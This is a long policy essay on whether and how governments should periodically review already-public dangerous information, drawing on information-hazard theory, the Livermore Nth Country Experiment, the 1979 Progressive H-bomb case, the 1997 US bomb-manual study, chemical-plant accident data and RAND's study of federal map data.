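# Ten-year reviews of dangerous public information and the triggers for restricting it

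## What makes public information dangerous and what a periodic review would decide

Some technical information that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as the genome of a dangerous virus or the layout of a chemical plant, could help a person do serious harm. Governments mostly leave such information unrestricted because it has many good uses and withdrawing it would achieve little. Those reasons depend on conditions that change, such as the price of laboratory equipment and the skill an attacker needs. A periodic review would decide, about once a decade, whether some class of public information had become dangerous enough to restrict.

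Searches found no government that runs a dedicated ten-year review of public information. The closest examples are seven cases in which courts, legislators, officials, scientists or companies tried or proposed part of such a review. One is a US statute that requires an assessment of catastrophic risk every ten years. The cases share a few ideas, most of which come from philosophy and from biosecurity, the field concerned with the misuse of biology.

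### Information hazards

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) gave the standard definition of an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either does harm or enables someone to do it. The term excludes false information, though that can do harm too, and it covers harms as small as a spoiled film ending. *What are information hazards?*, by the research group Convergence Analysis, adds that a hazard is only a risk, so the harm may never come, and that hazardous information can still be worth publishing if the benefits are larger.

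Bostrom distinguishes several ways in which information creates risk. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard comes from learning that something is possible, because a capable person can then work out the details on their own. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a fact that is already in print. An adversary has to search among countless ways to do harm, and anyone who singles out the most potent ones shortens the search. A government that published a ranked list of the most dangerous public facts after a periodic review would create this last hazard, so it would have to keep at least some of its findings confidential.

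The rules that apply to information depend on whether it is secret, about to appear or already public. Under the 2009 executive order on classification, a US official may classify information only if the government owns, produces or controls it and the official can reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security. The order also tells agencies to review their classification guides, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* (2010).

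The Congressional Research Service (2004) described a looser policy, dating from 1985, for results that scientists are about to publish. Under that policy, fundamental research stays unrestricted, and the government should use classification in the rare cases where it must restrict the research. Export controls also exempt fundamental research, but a project loses that exemption if its results go through prepublication review, a check for sensitive content before release. This gives researchers a reason to avoid the review.

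Neither arrangement fits a paper that has been in libraries for twenty years. The government cannot classify the paper's contents unless it controls them, the duty to review classification guides does not cover them, and no editor still has to decide whether to publish them.

### Marginal uplift

How much harm a public fact could do depends on its marginal uplift, meaning how much it adds to what a person could already do. A bread recipe printed on a bag of flour adds nothing for a professional baker. It helps a beginner with an oven a good deal, though perhaps less than a neighbour who looks at the failed first loaf and explains what went wrong. It doesn't help someone without an oven until ovens get cheap enough to buy, so the uplift varies between people and over time even though the recipe stays the same.

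*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) applies this test to biology. It calls information high risk only if it adds a significant capacity for harm beyond what is already widely available. Whether information meets that standard depends on who the likely adversaries are. Sharing an easily discovered fact adds little risk if they are few and highly capable, since they know it already or will soon find it, but if they are many and unskilled, it may give most of them something they could not have worked out alone. A reviewer who does not specify the adversary can therefore reach either conclusion about the same paper.

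### How the danger rises and falls

In *Seeking Security* (2004), a National Research Council committee examined whether the United States should limit access to the genomes of disease-causing microbes, many of which had been online for years. The committee recommended no new restrictions. It argued that open data speeds the development of vaccines and drugs, that nobody could control the files in practice, and that a genome by itself does not give anyone the ability to make a microbe more dangerous. Finding a change that would do so, the committee wrote, "would require a substantial and sophisticated effort." Unlike the argument about controlling the files, this last argument depends on the skills and equipment of 2004 and could stop being true as they improve.

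A judgment that information is safe to publish can expire because facts become more dangerous in combination. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle: each known piece is less hazardous the more pieces remain unknown, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. Publishing that piece makes every earlier publication more useful to an attacker. The 2004 committee saw a related difficulty with listing hazardous genomes. Data from harmless organisms can serve the same purposes as data from dangerous ones, so the list would have no natural cutoff.

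Equipment also gets cheaper. Lewis and colleagues advise judging a hazard by its likely future size as well as its present one, particularly where it depends on a technique whose price is about to drop. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, a set of interviews with biosecurity experts by a careers-advice organisation, one expert no longer accepts the 2004 judgement that the benefits of publishing every pathogen genome exceed the risk. The expert's reason is that DNA synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order from a known sequence, has become more accessible. (The expert credits the 2004 recommendation to the Fink Report, a sister study from the same academies.) A second expert finds it hard to imagine an attacker getting from a published genome to a usable weapon, because the practical steps are many, virologists train for decades, and suppliers can spot suspicious orders.

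The second expert's case depends heavily on training, which AI may partly replace. Much laboratory know-how never reaches the scientific literature, and Lewis and colleagues think its absence may be an important barrier to misuse. An AI model that can diagnose a failed attempt provides help that would otherwise come from an experienced person.

So far the plainest claim of this kind comes from computer security. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reported for CNN that Anthropic believes AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-backed hackers and individuals. The company's evidence on biology is harder to interpret. Anthropic found about 35 research efforts of possible concern in 30 days of activity, but the people in its case studies were working scientists, and it could not tell whether any of them meant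 harm. This is evidence that skilled people bring sensitive work to AI models, but it shows little about how much a model can help someone without those skills. The subject of a request also doesn't establish its purpose. In *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, Chivers (2026) quotes a Google DeepMind researcher who points out that the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also be used to make a weapon.

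Public information can also become less dangerous over time. A software patch makes an old flaw useless against every machine that has installed it, and a new drug can similarly reduce the danger of an old paper about a disease. In 2001 Australian researchers published work on a mouse virus that raised the possibility of a smallpox strain able to escape the vaccine. Some critics thought the paper should never have been published, but Lewis and colleagues report that other experts credit it with prompting the development of smallpox drugs, so that defence no longer depended on the vaccine alone. To respond to such developments, a review would need the power to lift controls as well as tighten them.

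### Why release is hard to reverse, and what secrecy costs

A government can release withheld information later but can seldom withdraw it once it is public. The National Research Council's committee noted that a microbe's whole genome fits in a file of a few megabytes, that companies and research centres had downloaded much of the data onto their own networks, and that copies probably existed in dozens or hundreds of places around the world. A user denied access to an American database could go to a foreign one. An expert consulted for *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) warned that information is very hard to contain once the government has it, even on a need-to-know basis.

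The irreversibility of publication is a reason for caution beforehand but a reason against restriction afterwards, because restriction burdens law-abiding users without removing the copies already in circulation. A late restriction can also draw attention to the information it is meant to hide. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. The more modest options left to a government are to keep new and more detailed versions from appearing or to make the old ones harder to find. The expert who regards the 2004 judgement as out of date takes roughly this view. That expert doubts that anyone can withdraw the published smallpox sequences, but sees no need to publicise those of new pandemic threats.

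Secrecy also has drawbacks, including for defenders. In 2013 researchers described what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could neutralise. A journal let them withhold its genetic sequence until a treatment existed. Lewis and colleagues point out that this also limited the number of groups able to work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked, so secrecy had prolonged a false alarm. One of the 80,000 Hours experts describes a similar problem for the people who check DNA orders for dangerous sequences, because the government tells them about only some of the sequences that worry it.

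Restricting information also slows science in general. The National Research Council's committee cited the 2003 SARS outbreak, when researchers needed to exchange data immediately and nobody could have predicted who would need which data.

The harm to public accountability is harder to measure. Needless secrecy about fallout from the nuclear tests of the 1950s and 1960s is probably one reason the public lost trust in the US Atomic Energy Commission. Bostrom, drawing on an essay by Arthur Kantrowitz, warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and that access to secrets is many insiders' main source of power. Another of the 80,000 Hours experts says that in biosecurity today, a few people have gained great influence through their concern about hazardous information, and that outsiders cannot check their reasoning because they cannot see it.

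### What a review would have to decide

A review would first have to estimate how large the hazard is. Reviewers would name the kind of person they fear, judge how much the information would help that person do harm now and over the coming decade, and weigh that against what defenders and everyone else gain from open access. They can calculate the expected harm by multiplying its likelihood by its size, though both figures are often guesses. *A Call for Self-Restraint in Disclosure of Sensitive Information*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a proposal for less public discussion of such material. Even its author conceded that the material's harmfulness was an unresolved question and perhaps the greatest obstacle to the plan. Lewis and colleagues hold that uncertainty should usually make people more careful, since underestimating a grave hazard does more harm than overestimating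 it. That rule alone would restrict a great deal, but they also observe that information that clarifies a hazard is very valuable, and in the botulinum case that information came from openness.

To decide whether a restriction is justified, a review needs an indicator, a threshold and a trigger. The indicator is something reviewers can measure over time, such as the price of DNA synthesis. The threshold is the value at which they must make a decision. The trigger ties that threshold, or some event, to a response agreed in advance. The National Research Council's committee came close to proposing such a system when it asked for regular expert review of genome science in case future advances warranted monitoring or restricting access. But it did not set an interval or say which findings would warrant either step, so a reader in 2026 cannot tell from its recommendation whether cheaper synthesis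 is reason enough to act.

Responses range from doing nothing, which Bostrom thinks is often best, to legal prohibition. Atanda and colleagues at the research organisation RAND list four increasingly restrictive options for research that an institution produces itself: publishing everything, publishing without the methods or sensitive data, sharing the results only with selected people, or not doing the research. Most of these options become less effective once the information is public.

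| Response | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| No action | Authors publish in full | Access stays open until the next review |
| Voluntary restraint | Authors leave out the most dangerous details | Writers and institutions stop drawing attention to the material |
| Partial removal | Authors withhold methods or data | Hosts take down the most detailed version, but copies remain |
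| Tiered access | Users meet stricter conditions for riskier material | The main source checks its users, but other sources may not |
| Need-to-know sharing | Only chosen recipients see the results | Useful mainly for new additions |
| Legal prohibition | The law forbids the research or its release | The law forbids further distribution, and enforcement has to reach people who obtained the material lawfully |

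Tiered access is the middle way that attracts the most interest. James Smith and Jonas Sandbrink, in an abstract in infoDOCKET's *Making Science More Open Is Good for Research but Bad for Security* (2022), suggest that controlling access could serve both open science and security for the riskiest biological research. The 2004 committee considered a mild form, in which users of genome databases would register their names and institutions, and many participants in its workshop at first found the idea reasonable. The committee rejected it because a determined attacker would get round it, other countries might not adopt it, and scientists feared that rivals could use the records to work out what they were studying. The first two objections are weaker for data that nobody has yet released than for data that already exists in many copies.

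Finally, most of the people who know enough to judge have a financial, professional or institutional stake that could bias them. Bostrom expects scholars to overrate the value of their own fields and suggests bringing in outsiders. Security officials may make the opposite error, for the reasons Kantrowitz gave. The National Research Council's committee thought a new federal biosecurity board might take on the reviewing, but worried that the National Institutes of Health, a major funder of the research in question, would manage the board. RAND's framework provides for an independent body of experts in difficult cases, but the organisation's own leadership decides when to convene it and makes the final decision.

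## Two tests of secrecy about nuclear weapon design

One way to test what public information makes possible is to give it to capable people and see what they produce. An American weapons laboratory did this in the 1960s with the atomic bomb. In 1979 a magazine writer did something similar with the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, and the government went to court to stop him publishing the result.

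### The Nth Country Experiment

After France became the fourth country to test a nuclear weapon, in 1960, American analysts began to worry that an unknown number of others might follow. They called this the Nth country problem. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, tested one part of the problem from May 1964 to April 1967: whether a few capable physicists who were unfamiliar with nuclear weapons could design one from unclassified material.

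The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified US records, has reconstructed how the experiment worked. David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates, began the design. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers, but they had to avoid classified information. Their task was to design a weapon that would give a small country more influence abroad even if it built only a few.

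The committee that monitored the work communicated with the physicists only in writing, so that its members' facial expressions would not reveal whether an idea was good. The physicists also recorded what they knew about weapons at the start and noted possible security leaks they came across.

The laboratory expected the project to take a year, but it took nearly three, with the physicists working part-time. They learned that they had succeeded only after presenting the design at Livermore, when James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them it would have exploded with a force on the scale of the Hiroshima bomb. Nobody built the device, so this verdict rests on expert judgement. The physicists thought their design was credible without a test, but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one.

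Three years is only a rough measure of how hard the problem was. Two reviewers of the experiment, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, pointed out that the physicists had chosen the harder of two known approaches partly because it was more interesting, and that a government in a hurry might choose the easier one. But Frank doubted that any three physicists could have done it. These three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and the laboratory had picked them for their ability to do independent research. They also had the advantage of knowing that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists at Los Alamos had not been sure of.

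The experiment ended with a design and did not test whether a country's engineers could turn it into a working weapon. The physicists assumed that their imaginary country already had laboratories, explosives plants and workshops. According to estimates in an appendix to their report, the weapon's main expense would be making the plutonium, which required plants costing about $60 million, plus roughly $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. Frank doubted the popular belief that the secret of the bomb could pass to another country on a few sheets of paper. The National Security Archive links his doubts to tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire through practice and from colleagues rather than from documents.

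Dobson and Selden spent the following months briefing the CIA, the State Department and other agencies, in the style of a television news programme. The National Security Archive's account does not mention officials agreeing in advance how to respond if the physicists succeeded. Frank told his audiences that the only unclassified facts were that the physicists had used open sources and had succeeded. The Department of Energy still withholds their bibliography, although every item in it was unclassified. A list of the publications they found useful would be an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense.

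### The restricted data rule

The physicists needed security clearances even though they were not supposed to see any secrets, because the law would treat whatever they designed as secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act, first passed in 1946 and rewritten in 1954, all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons counts as Restricted Data unless the government has declassified it. So does data on producing fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that a bomb needs. In *'Born Classified'* (1979), a column for the New York Law Journal, James Goodale explained how unusual this is. The government only has to show that the information fits the definition and that the publisher had reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. It doesn't have to show that it ever classified the information or that anyone leaked it.

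The rule therefore covers information outside the government's control, which ordinary classification cannot do. Title 42 of the U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*, also requires officials to review Restricted Data continuously and decide what they can release "without undue risk to the common defense and security."

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) requires the Department of Energy to check its classification guides at least every five years to see whether each secret still meets the criteria. Officials consider whether the information would significantly help another country or a terrorist group get a weapon, whether publication would benefit the public, and whether the facts are so widely known that classifying them would make the classification system less credible. They cannot classify new information if there is significant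 doubt about the need to do so.

This review takes place every five years rather than every ten, but it covers only information that is still secret. The schedule doesn't require officials to check whether published information has become more dangerous. Officials may restrict new information in a subject they had previously declassified, but not if that information has already spread widely in the open literature. The Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can also classify information that a private person produces without government help, but must do so in writing, and the department must announce publicly that they have done so.

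### The *Progressive* case

Howard Morland was a freelance writer and activist with little training in physics and no security clearance. As Wilson (2021) recounts in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of the subject, Morland figured out how a hydrogen bomb works from encyclopedia articles and interviews with weapons scientists. He wrote up his findings for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin. Its editor, Erwin Knoll, hoped to show that secrecy did not keep the country safe.

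In late February 1979 the magazine's managing editor sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the article's technical accuracy. Officials replied that much of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, Knoll told them he could hardly believe that a writer with Morland's background had learned such an important secret so easily. The magazine turned down the offer, and on 26 March Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction against publishing the restricted material. As far as Warren knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

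Warren set out his reasons in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (U.S. District Court, W.D. Wisconsin, 1979). The government admitted that some of the material was already public, but argued that scattered facts could become dangerous when combined. The physicist Hans Bethe testified in writing that the article's main ideas did not appear in the public literature. Warren agreed, and added that Morland had needed skill to tell which public facts mattered and to ask the right questions. Lewis and colleagues later made a similar point about biology, comparing a dangerous project to a puzzle.

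Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He did not think anyone could build one in a basement, because it takes a large industry and a team of talented scientists. He noted that only five countries had the weapon about 26 years after the first American explosion, and took this as a sign that the information was harder to get than the magazine claimed. This is weak evidence, because a shortage of suitable industry would also explain why so few countries had the weapon.

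Warren based his decision on what he called the "disparity of risk." He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously harm press freedom but a later court could correct the mistake, whereas wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war, which nobody could reverse. He also saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. The disparity-of-risk argument gives very little weight to probability. Warren put no figure on the chance that the article would lead to a war, and a judge who applied his reasoning consistently would have to suppress almost anything that an expert could connect to a catastrophe. US officials considered again how far the First Amendment protects dangerous instructions when they studied bomb-making manuals in 1997.

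Meanwhile, other people were publishing similar material. In a recording from MPR (1979), the Minnesota public radio network, Knoll said that Joe Manning, a reporter for the *Milwaukee Sentinel*, had spent a week in public libraries and written his own article about thermonuclear weapons without any contact with the magazine. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that they believed revealed the secret. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, the Department of Energy classified this letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway.

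In September a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, published another letter, in which a private citizen named Charles Hansen described the design. The government dropped its suit a day later, according to *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* (Babcock and O'Toole, 1979) in the *Washington Post*. The U.S. Court of Appeals, Seventh Circuit, dismissed the case, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), on 1 October. The injunction made Morland's article famous and delayed its publication by six months, from the magazine's May issue to November.

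### What a review could take from the two cases

The Livermore experiment produced a measurement, which most judgements about dangerous information lack. If a government repeated the experiment every ten years under the same rules, the time each team needed would indicate whether the public literature was becoming more useful to a weapon designer. A single run provides only a starting point. The experiment also had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much the open literature added to what the physicists could have worked out themselves. Later trials of AI models address this problem by testing people with and without the model.

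Morland's article is a less reliable test of what the public literature contained. He had talked to weapons scientists, and any of them could have unintentionally steered him away from a wrong guess. Babcock and O'Toole reported that officials suspected sympathetic scientists at Argonne and Livermore of helping the writers, who insisted that they had used only public information. Even if the Argonne physicists were right about the published sources, people who work at a national laboratory can recognise which sources matter more easily than an outsider can. Livermore's rule about written communication prevented this kind of help. Manning's week in the libraries comes closer to a fair test, although newspaper readers could not tell whether he had got the physics right.

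The government couldn't correct or endorse such articles without giving something away. Its present rules forbid anyone with access to Restricted Data to comment on whether published material is secret or accurate, because a comment could do more damage than the publication. By suing to suppress Morland's article, the government commented on it very conspicuously and told every foreign weapons programme that it was worth reading. Wilson raises the possibility that the government itself leaked the secret in this way. A periodic review that ended in a public restriction would run the same risk, which would be greatest for material that few people had noticed.

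The case also shows that a court is poorly placed to do a reviewer's job. Warren had less than three weeks between the filing of the suit and his decision. He considered appointing a panel of neutral experts, but concluded that it would only add more opinions to those he already had. Instead he proposed a panel of five mediators, with two weapons scientists, two media representatives, and a lawyer or retired judge to lead them. He would choose the scientists and media representatives from names supplied by both sides. The panel would have had ten days to look for a compromise on the specific passages. Both parties had to consent to the panel, and he issued the injunction the same day without their agreement.

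The Federation of American Scientists had suggested the settlement outside court, warning Warren that similar disputes could arise over other technologies, including recombinant DNA. The mediation plan at least treated both weapons scientists and journalists as having a stake in the answer. Outsiders had a harder time checking the later proceedings. When the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, the court's written response was classified, and the defendants could not read it.

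### Controlling materials instead of information

One reply to both cases is that secrecy about design was never the main defence against nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive regards access to fissile material as the most significant barrier to their spread, and the cost estimates from Livermore support this view. A country that had Dobson and Selden's design but no plutonium would still have had no bomb. Plutonium is also easier to control than ideas, because inspectors can count and guard it. Soon after the war, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, argued for a system that focused more on materials than on documents.

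If this reply is right, a government could tolerate the disclosures of 1979 because it had another line of defence, and their apparent harmlessness would be a poor guide to hazards that lack one. An attacker who learns of a serious software flaw may need only a computer to exploit it. Biology is in between. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse a suspicious customer, but their equipment is getting cheaper, and a microbe multiplies once someone has made it.

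Control of materials and control of information partly overlap. The Atomic Energy Act restricts data on producing fissile material as well as data on weapons. The Department of Energy's current rules presume that details of critical production steps are secret, but that general descriptions of the processes are not. Secrecy about how to make fissile material may therefore deserve some of the credit that people give to control of the material itself. The two policies have operated together since 1946, so neither the experiment nor the court case can show how well either policy would have worked alone.

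A reviewer could still use the distinction to decide which information matters most. Where a physical bottleneck exists, details that would help someone get round it deserve more protection than a description of what they could do afterwards. If the only bottleneck is practical skill, an inspector has nothing to count, and a government would have to test people, much as Livermore did, to find out whether the skill was becoming easier to acquire.

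## US reviews of bomb manuals, chemical plant data and maps, 1997 to 2004

Between 1997 and 2004, US officials and their contractors reviewed bomb-making manuals, accident scenarios for chemical plants, and government maps and location data. The manuals and maps were already public, and the scenarios were about to be. Controlling rare materials gives little protection against ordinary bombs or attacks on chemical plants, because the bombs can be made without plutonium and the plants already hold the substances an attacker would want to release.

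### The 1997 study of bomb-making manuals

In June 1995, less than two months after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on distributing information about making explosives. It would have applied to anyone who intended or knew that someone would probably use the information for a crime. The Senate approved the ban unanimously, but the conference committee that reconciled the House and Senate bills replaced it with a study. Section 709 of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996 ordered the Attorney General to answer six questions:

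- how much instruction on making bombs and weapons of mass destruction the public could obtain
- how far terrorists had used it
- how likely they were to use it in future
- how existing federal law applied to it
- whether new laws were needed and would help
- how far the First Amendment protected it

The Department of Justice (1997) assigned its review of bomb manuals to a committee of its own lawyers and officials from the FBI and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF). The committee easily confirmed that such information was available. In a cursory search of the Library of Congress, it found at least 50 publications largely about making bombs and similar weapons, and it found more than 110 texts on a single website. Some of the material useful for making bombs, such as a 1918 guide to clearing rocks from farmland, was written for innocent purposes.

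The committee printed titles and excerpts in its report after deciding that would-be bombers could already find the material so easily that a report to Congress added no risk. The Department of Energy has taken the opposite view of the Livermore physicists' reading list and still withholds it.

The evidence that criminals had used the manuals was mostly circumstantial. Investigators found manuals in the possession of people connected with the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, and in the home of a man convicted of killing a federal judge with a bomb. ATF knew of at least 30 bombings and four attempts between 1985 and June 1996 in which investigators recovered instructions that suspects had taken from the internet. The committee treated possession as a sign of use. The evidence was more direct in a few cases. Members of a Minnesota tax protest group learned to make the poison ricin from a mail-order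 pamphlet, and a bombing suspect in Kansas admitted copying a device described in a *Reader's Digest* crime story.

None of this shows how much more the suspects could do with the manuals than without them. The committee did not report how many bombings were carried out without a manual, or how many people owned manuals and harmed nobody. It cited an FBI survey in which bombing incidents rose almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, but the FBI had not tried to relate the rise to the spread of instructions. The committee acknowledged having "no empirical data" on what share of the increase, if any, was due to the instructions. Investigators' files might have allowed a better test, comparing how often devices worked for suspects with and without manuals.

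The department knew of no nuclear explosion produced from published instructions, but it did know of about 117 nuclear threats since 1970. Roughly half of them used sketches or phrases from public sources, including thrillers. This material may have made the threats more believable without enabling anyone to carry them out. Instructions could also hurt the people who followed them. In August 1996 two Massachusetts boys, aged 11 and 14, suffered bad burns while trying a recipe from the internet.

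### What the First Amendment allows

The committee's legal analysis is more useful to a later reviewer than its evidence about crime. The analysis distinguished between urging people to break the law, publishing true information, and using information to take part in a crime.

Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish speech that urges lawbreaking only if the speaker means to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Supreme Court protected a demonstrator who shouted that the crowd would take the street later, because he was at most advocating illegal action at some indefinite future time. The Department of Justice doubted that a book on general sale could ever meet the *Brandenburg* test.

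The leading case on publishing true, lawfully obtained information was *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), about a newspaper that had printed a rape victim's name. Under that case, the government may punish such publication, if at all, only when the punishment is narrowly tailored to an interest of the highest order. The committee assumed that keeping bomb instructions from violent criminals was such an interest. But a ban would fail on tailoring, because punishing one publisher would achieve little while the same facts remained available in encyclopedias and mining manuals, which Congress was not going to outlaw. Courts had also refused to hold publishers liable merely because they could have foreseen that some reader would misuse what they printed.

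Speech that forms part of a crime gets much less protection. A lookout who warns burglars that someone is coming is an accomplice, even though the lookout only conveys information. It does not matter whether the information is public. A professor may show architecture students a bank's blueprint, but a person who gives robbers the same blueprint to help them is guilty of aiding the robbery, even if it came from a textbook.

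This analysis greatly limits what a ten-year review could achieve in the United States. If reviewers found that widely available instructions had become far more dangerous, the government would have a stronger interest in suppressing them, but a general ban would still fail the tailoring requirement. The committee thought the same difficulty would arise if the government tried to punish people for spreading nuclear Restricted Data already in the public domain, unless they meant to harm the United States or help a foreign nation. The more promising legal options are to punish people who share information to assist a crime and to limit what the government itself publishes.

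### The law on intent

The committee concluded that existing criminal law left a gap. A person who handed out bomb instructions in the hope of an attack that never took place might have broken no federal law. Conspiracy requires an agreement, solicitation requires an attempt to persuade someone, and aiding and abetting applies only if someone goes on to commit the crime. Other statutes covered helping with certain terrorist offences or teaching techniques for use in a civil disorder.

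Feinstein's wording would have closed this gap but might have covered too many people, since any publisher of an encyclopedia can foresee that some reader will misuse it. The Department of Justice therefore proposed two narrower offences. The first applied to distributors who intend the information to be used for a crime. The second applied to those who give it to a particular person, knowing that this person intends to use it for a crime. A bookseller could still sell a manual to the public but would have to refuse a customer who announced a plan to bomb someone. The committee also considered requiring only "reasonable cause to believe" that a recipient would commit a crime. It preferred the stricter wording because the looser test might frighten publishers who knew that their audience included some suspicious people.

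The committee was less sure about a publisher who wants to help criminals but doesn't know who they are. *Rice v. Paladin* concerned a man who bought the book *Hit Man* by mail order and followed its instructions when he killed three people in Maryland. For the purposes of an early ruling, the publisher accepted that it had intended criminals to use the book. The trial judge still held that the First Amendment protected the book. The committee thought this was a mistake, though it conceded that intent would be hard to prove against a publisher who denied it. An appeals court reversed the ruling in November 1997 and allowed the victims' families to continue their suit.

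By then Feinstein had reintroduced the ban. In the U.S. Senate's debate on the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997), she complained that the Senate had passed it twice by unanimous consent and that conference committees had removed it both times. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online*, First Amendment concerns delayed the measure through three Congresses, and the 1997 report helped it to pass. It became law in 1999 and is now section 842(p) of the U.S. Code, in the chapter *Importation, Manufacture, Distribution and Storage of Explosive Materials* (2017). Congress kept the two offences but narrowed them further by requiring the crime the distributor has in mind to be a federal crime of violence. The maximum sentence is 20 years, according to the text reproduced by TRAC, a research organisation that collects data on federal enforcement.

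Under Section 842(p), a prosecutor has to prove what the distributor intended or knew, but does not have to show that the instructions were rare, accurate or effective. Because the law does not depend on how dangerous the information is, it needs no periodic review of the hazard and will not go out of date as tools improve. But it does not cover an author who means well and makes a terrible crime easier, which is what most worries people about scientific publishing.

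### Accident scenarios for chemical plants

Officials have more freedom to restrict information that the government itself collects and publishes. Under rules based on the Clean Air Act, plants with large amounts of dangerous chemicals had to send accident plans to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) by June 1999. Each plan included an off-site consequence analysis, which estimated how far a worst-case release could spread and how many people lived within that distance. The EPA had planned to put these analyses on the internet, but the FBI and others objected that a terrorist could search them to find the deadliest target in the country.

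In August 1999 Congress passed the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act, which suspended internet release of the scenarios for a year. The law called for one assessment of how much posting them would increase the risk of crime, and another of how far disclosure would encourage plants to prevent accidents. Officials then had to write a rule that took account of both. The Department of Justice's *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity* (2000) notes that the act still required public access to information about the worst a chemical release could do.

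The Department of Justice concluded that posting the scenarios online would increase the risk of an attack. The EPA, which carried out the other assessment, concluded that disclosure would probably reduce the number and severity of accidents. Both conclusions can be true, but they are hard to weigh against each other. Chemical accidents happen regularly, so an analyst can estimate how many a policy might prevent, but there is no comparable record for estimating the probability of a rare deliberate attack.

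A compromise rule followed in August 2000. It let visitors to at least 50 federal reading rooms see the scenarios for up to ten plants a month. They had to identify themselves, and could take notes but not make copies. This form of tiered access leaves the information public but makes it slow to collect.

Right-to-know groups and people living near plants had wanted full disclosure, arguing that neighbours need to know the danger and that public pressure makes plants safer. The reading rooms met some of this need. A person worried about one plant could find out about it, if they knew the room existed and could travel to it. The rooms were much less useful to a journalist or researcher who wanted to compare hundreds of plants. An attacker choosing a target would want to make the same comparison, so a rule that hinders attackers will also hinder journalists and researchers. A group could get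 round the monthly limit by sending several people, though each would have to show identification.

Public access has since narrowed in some respects. After the attacks of September 2001, the EPA removed the remaining parts of the accident plans from its website. In 2024 it introduced an online search tool for the less sensitive parts, which never included the worst-case scenarios. It took the tool down in April 2025.

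### RAND's study of maps and location data

Other agencies took information offline after September 2001, often hurriedly and with little guidance. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which makes maps for the military and intelligence services, asked RAND whether such information helped attackers. RAND's *Mapping the Risks* (2004) covers geospatial information, which is anything that describes where places are and what is there, from road maps and aerial photographs to lists of factory addresses.

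The researchers first imagined a range of attacks on American sites to work out what information an attacker would need. They found that information for choosing a target is abundant, but planning an attack requires current details of the site's interior, operations and security, which are much scarcer in public sources. An attacker can also visit many sites in person or change the plan to suit the available information, so the loss of one source is unlikely to stop an attack. The main exception is information that reveals a hidden weak point, such as a place where a power grid depends on a single link.

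The researchers derived three tests from this analysis: whether the information would be useful to an attacker, whether the attacker could get it elsewhere, and whether the security benefits of restricting it would outweigh the disadvantages to the public.

RAND researchers searched more than 5,000 federal websites and identified 465 programmes and offices, in 30 agencies and departments, that published geospatial information. From these they chose 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain sensitive information. RAND's mapping specialists gave a first impression of each dataset, and then targeting specialists judged how much it would help an attacker.

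| Judgement | Datasets | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially relevant at first glance | 493 | 78.4% |
| Potentially useful to an attacker | 36 | 5.7% |
| Potentially useful and hard to find elsewhere | 4 | 0.6% |
| Essential to an attack | 0 | 0% |

The number of flagged datasets fell most when the targeting specialists joined the discussion. People who knew the data well but had not considered attackers' needs flagged nearly fourteen times as many datasets as the two groups did together, so an agency that left the decision to its data managers might restrict far too much. But the targeting specialists were also relying on judgement. Nobody gave the datasets to a team and asked it to plan an attack, as Livermore had done with the nuclear literature.

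The researchers searched more than 2,000 non-federal websites to test whether the information was available elsewhere. They found over 300 alternative sources, including trade publications, university libraries and local governments. A scuba-diving website described the currents around an offshore oil platform. Much of the information in the federal datasets was just the locations of sites, which anyone could get from a phone book or a road map.

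### How far RAND's result goes

The title of RAND's 2004 press release, *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists*, is more confident than the study supports. The researchers wrote that they could not rule out that federal information gave attackers some special benefit. They also excluded sensitive information that someone might create by combining data from several sources, although the government had relied on that danger in the *Progressive* case.

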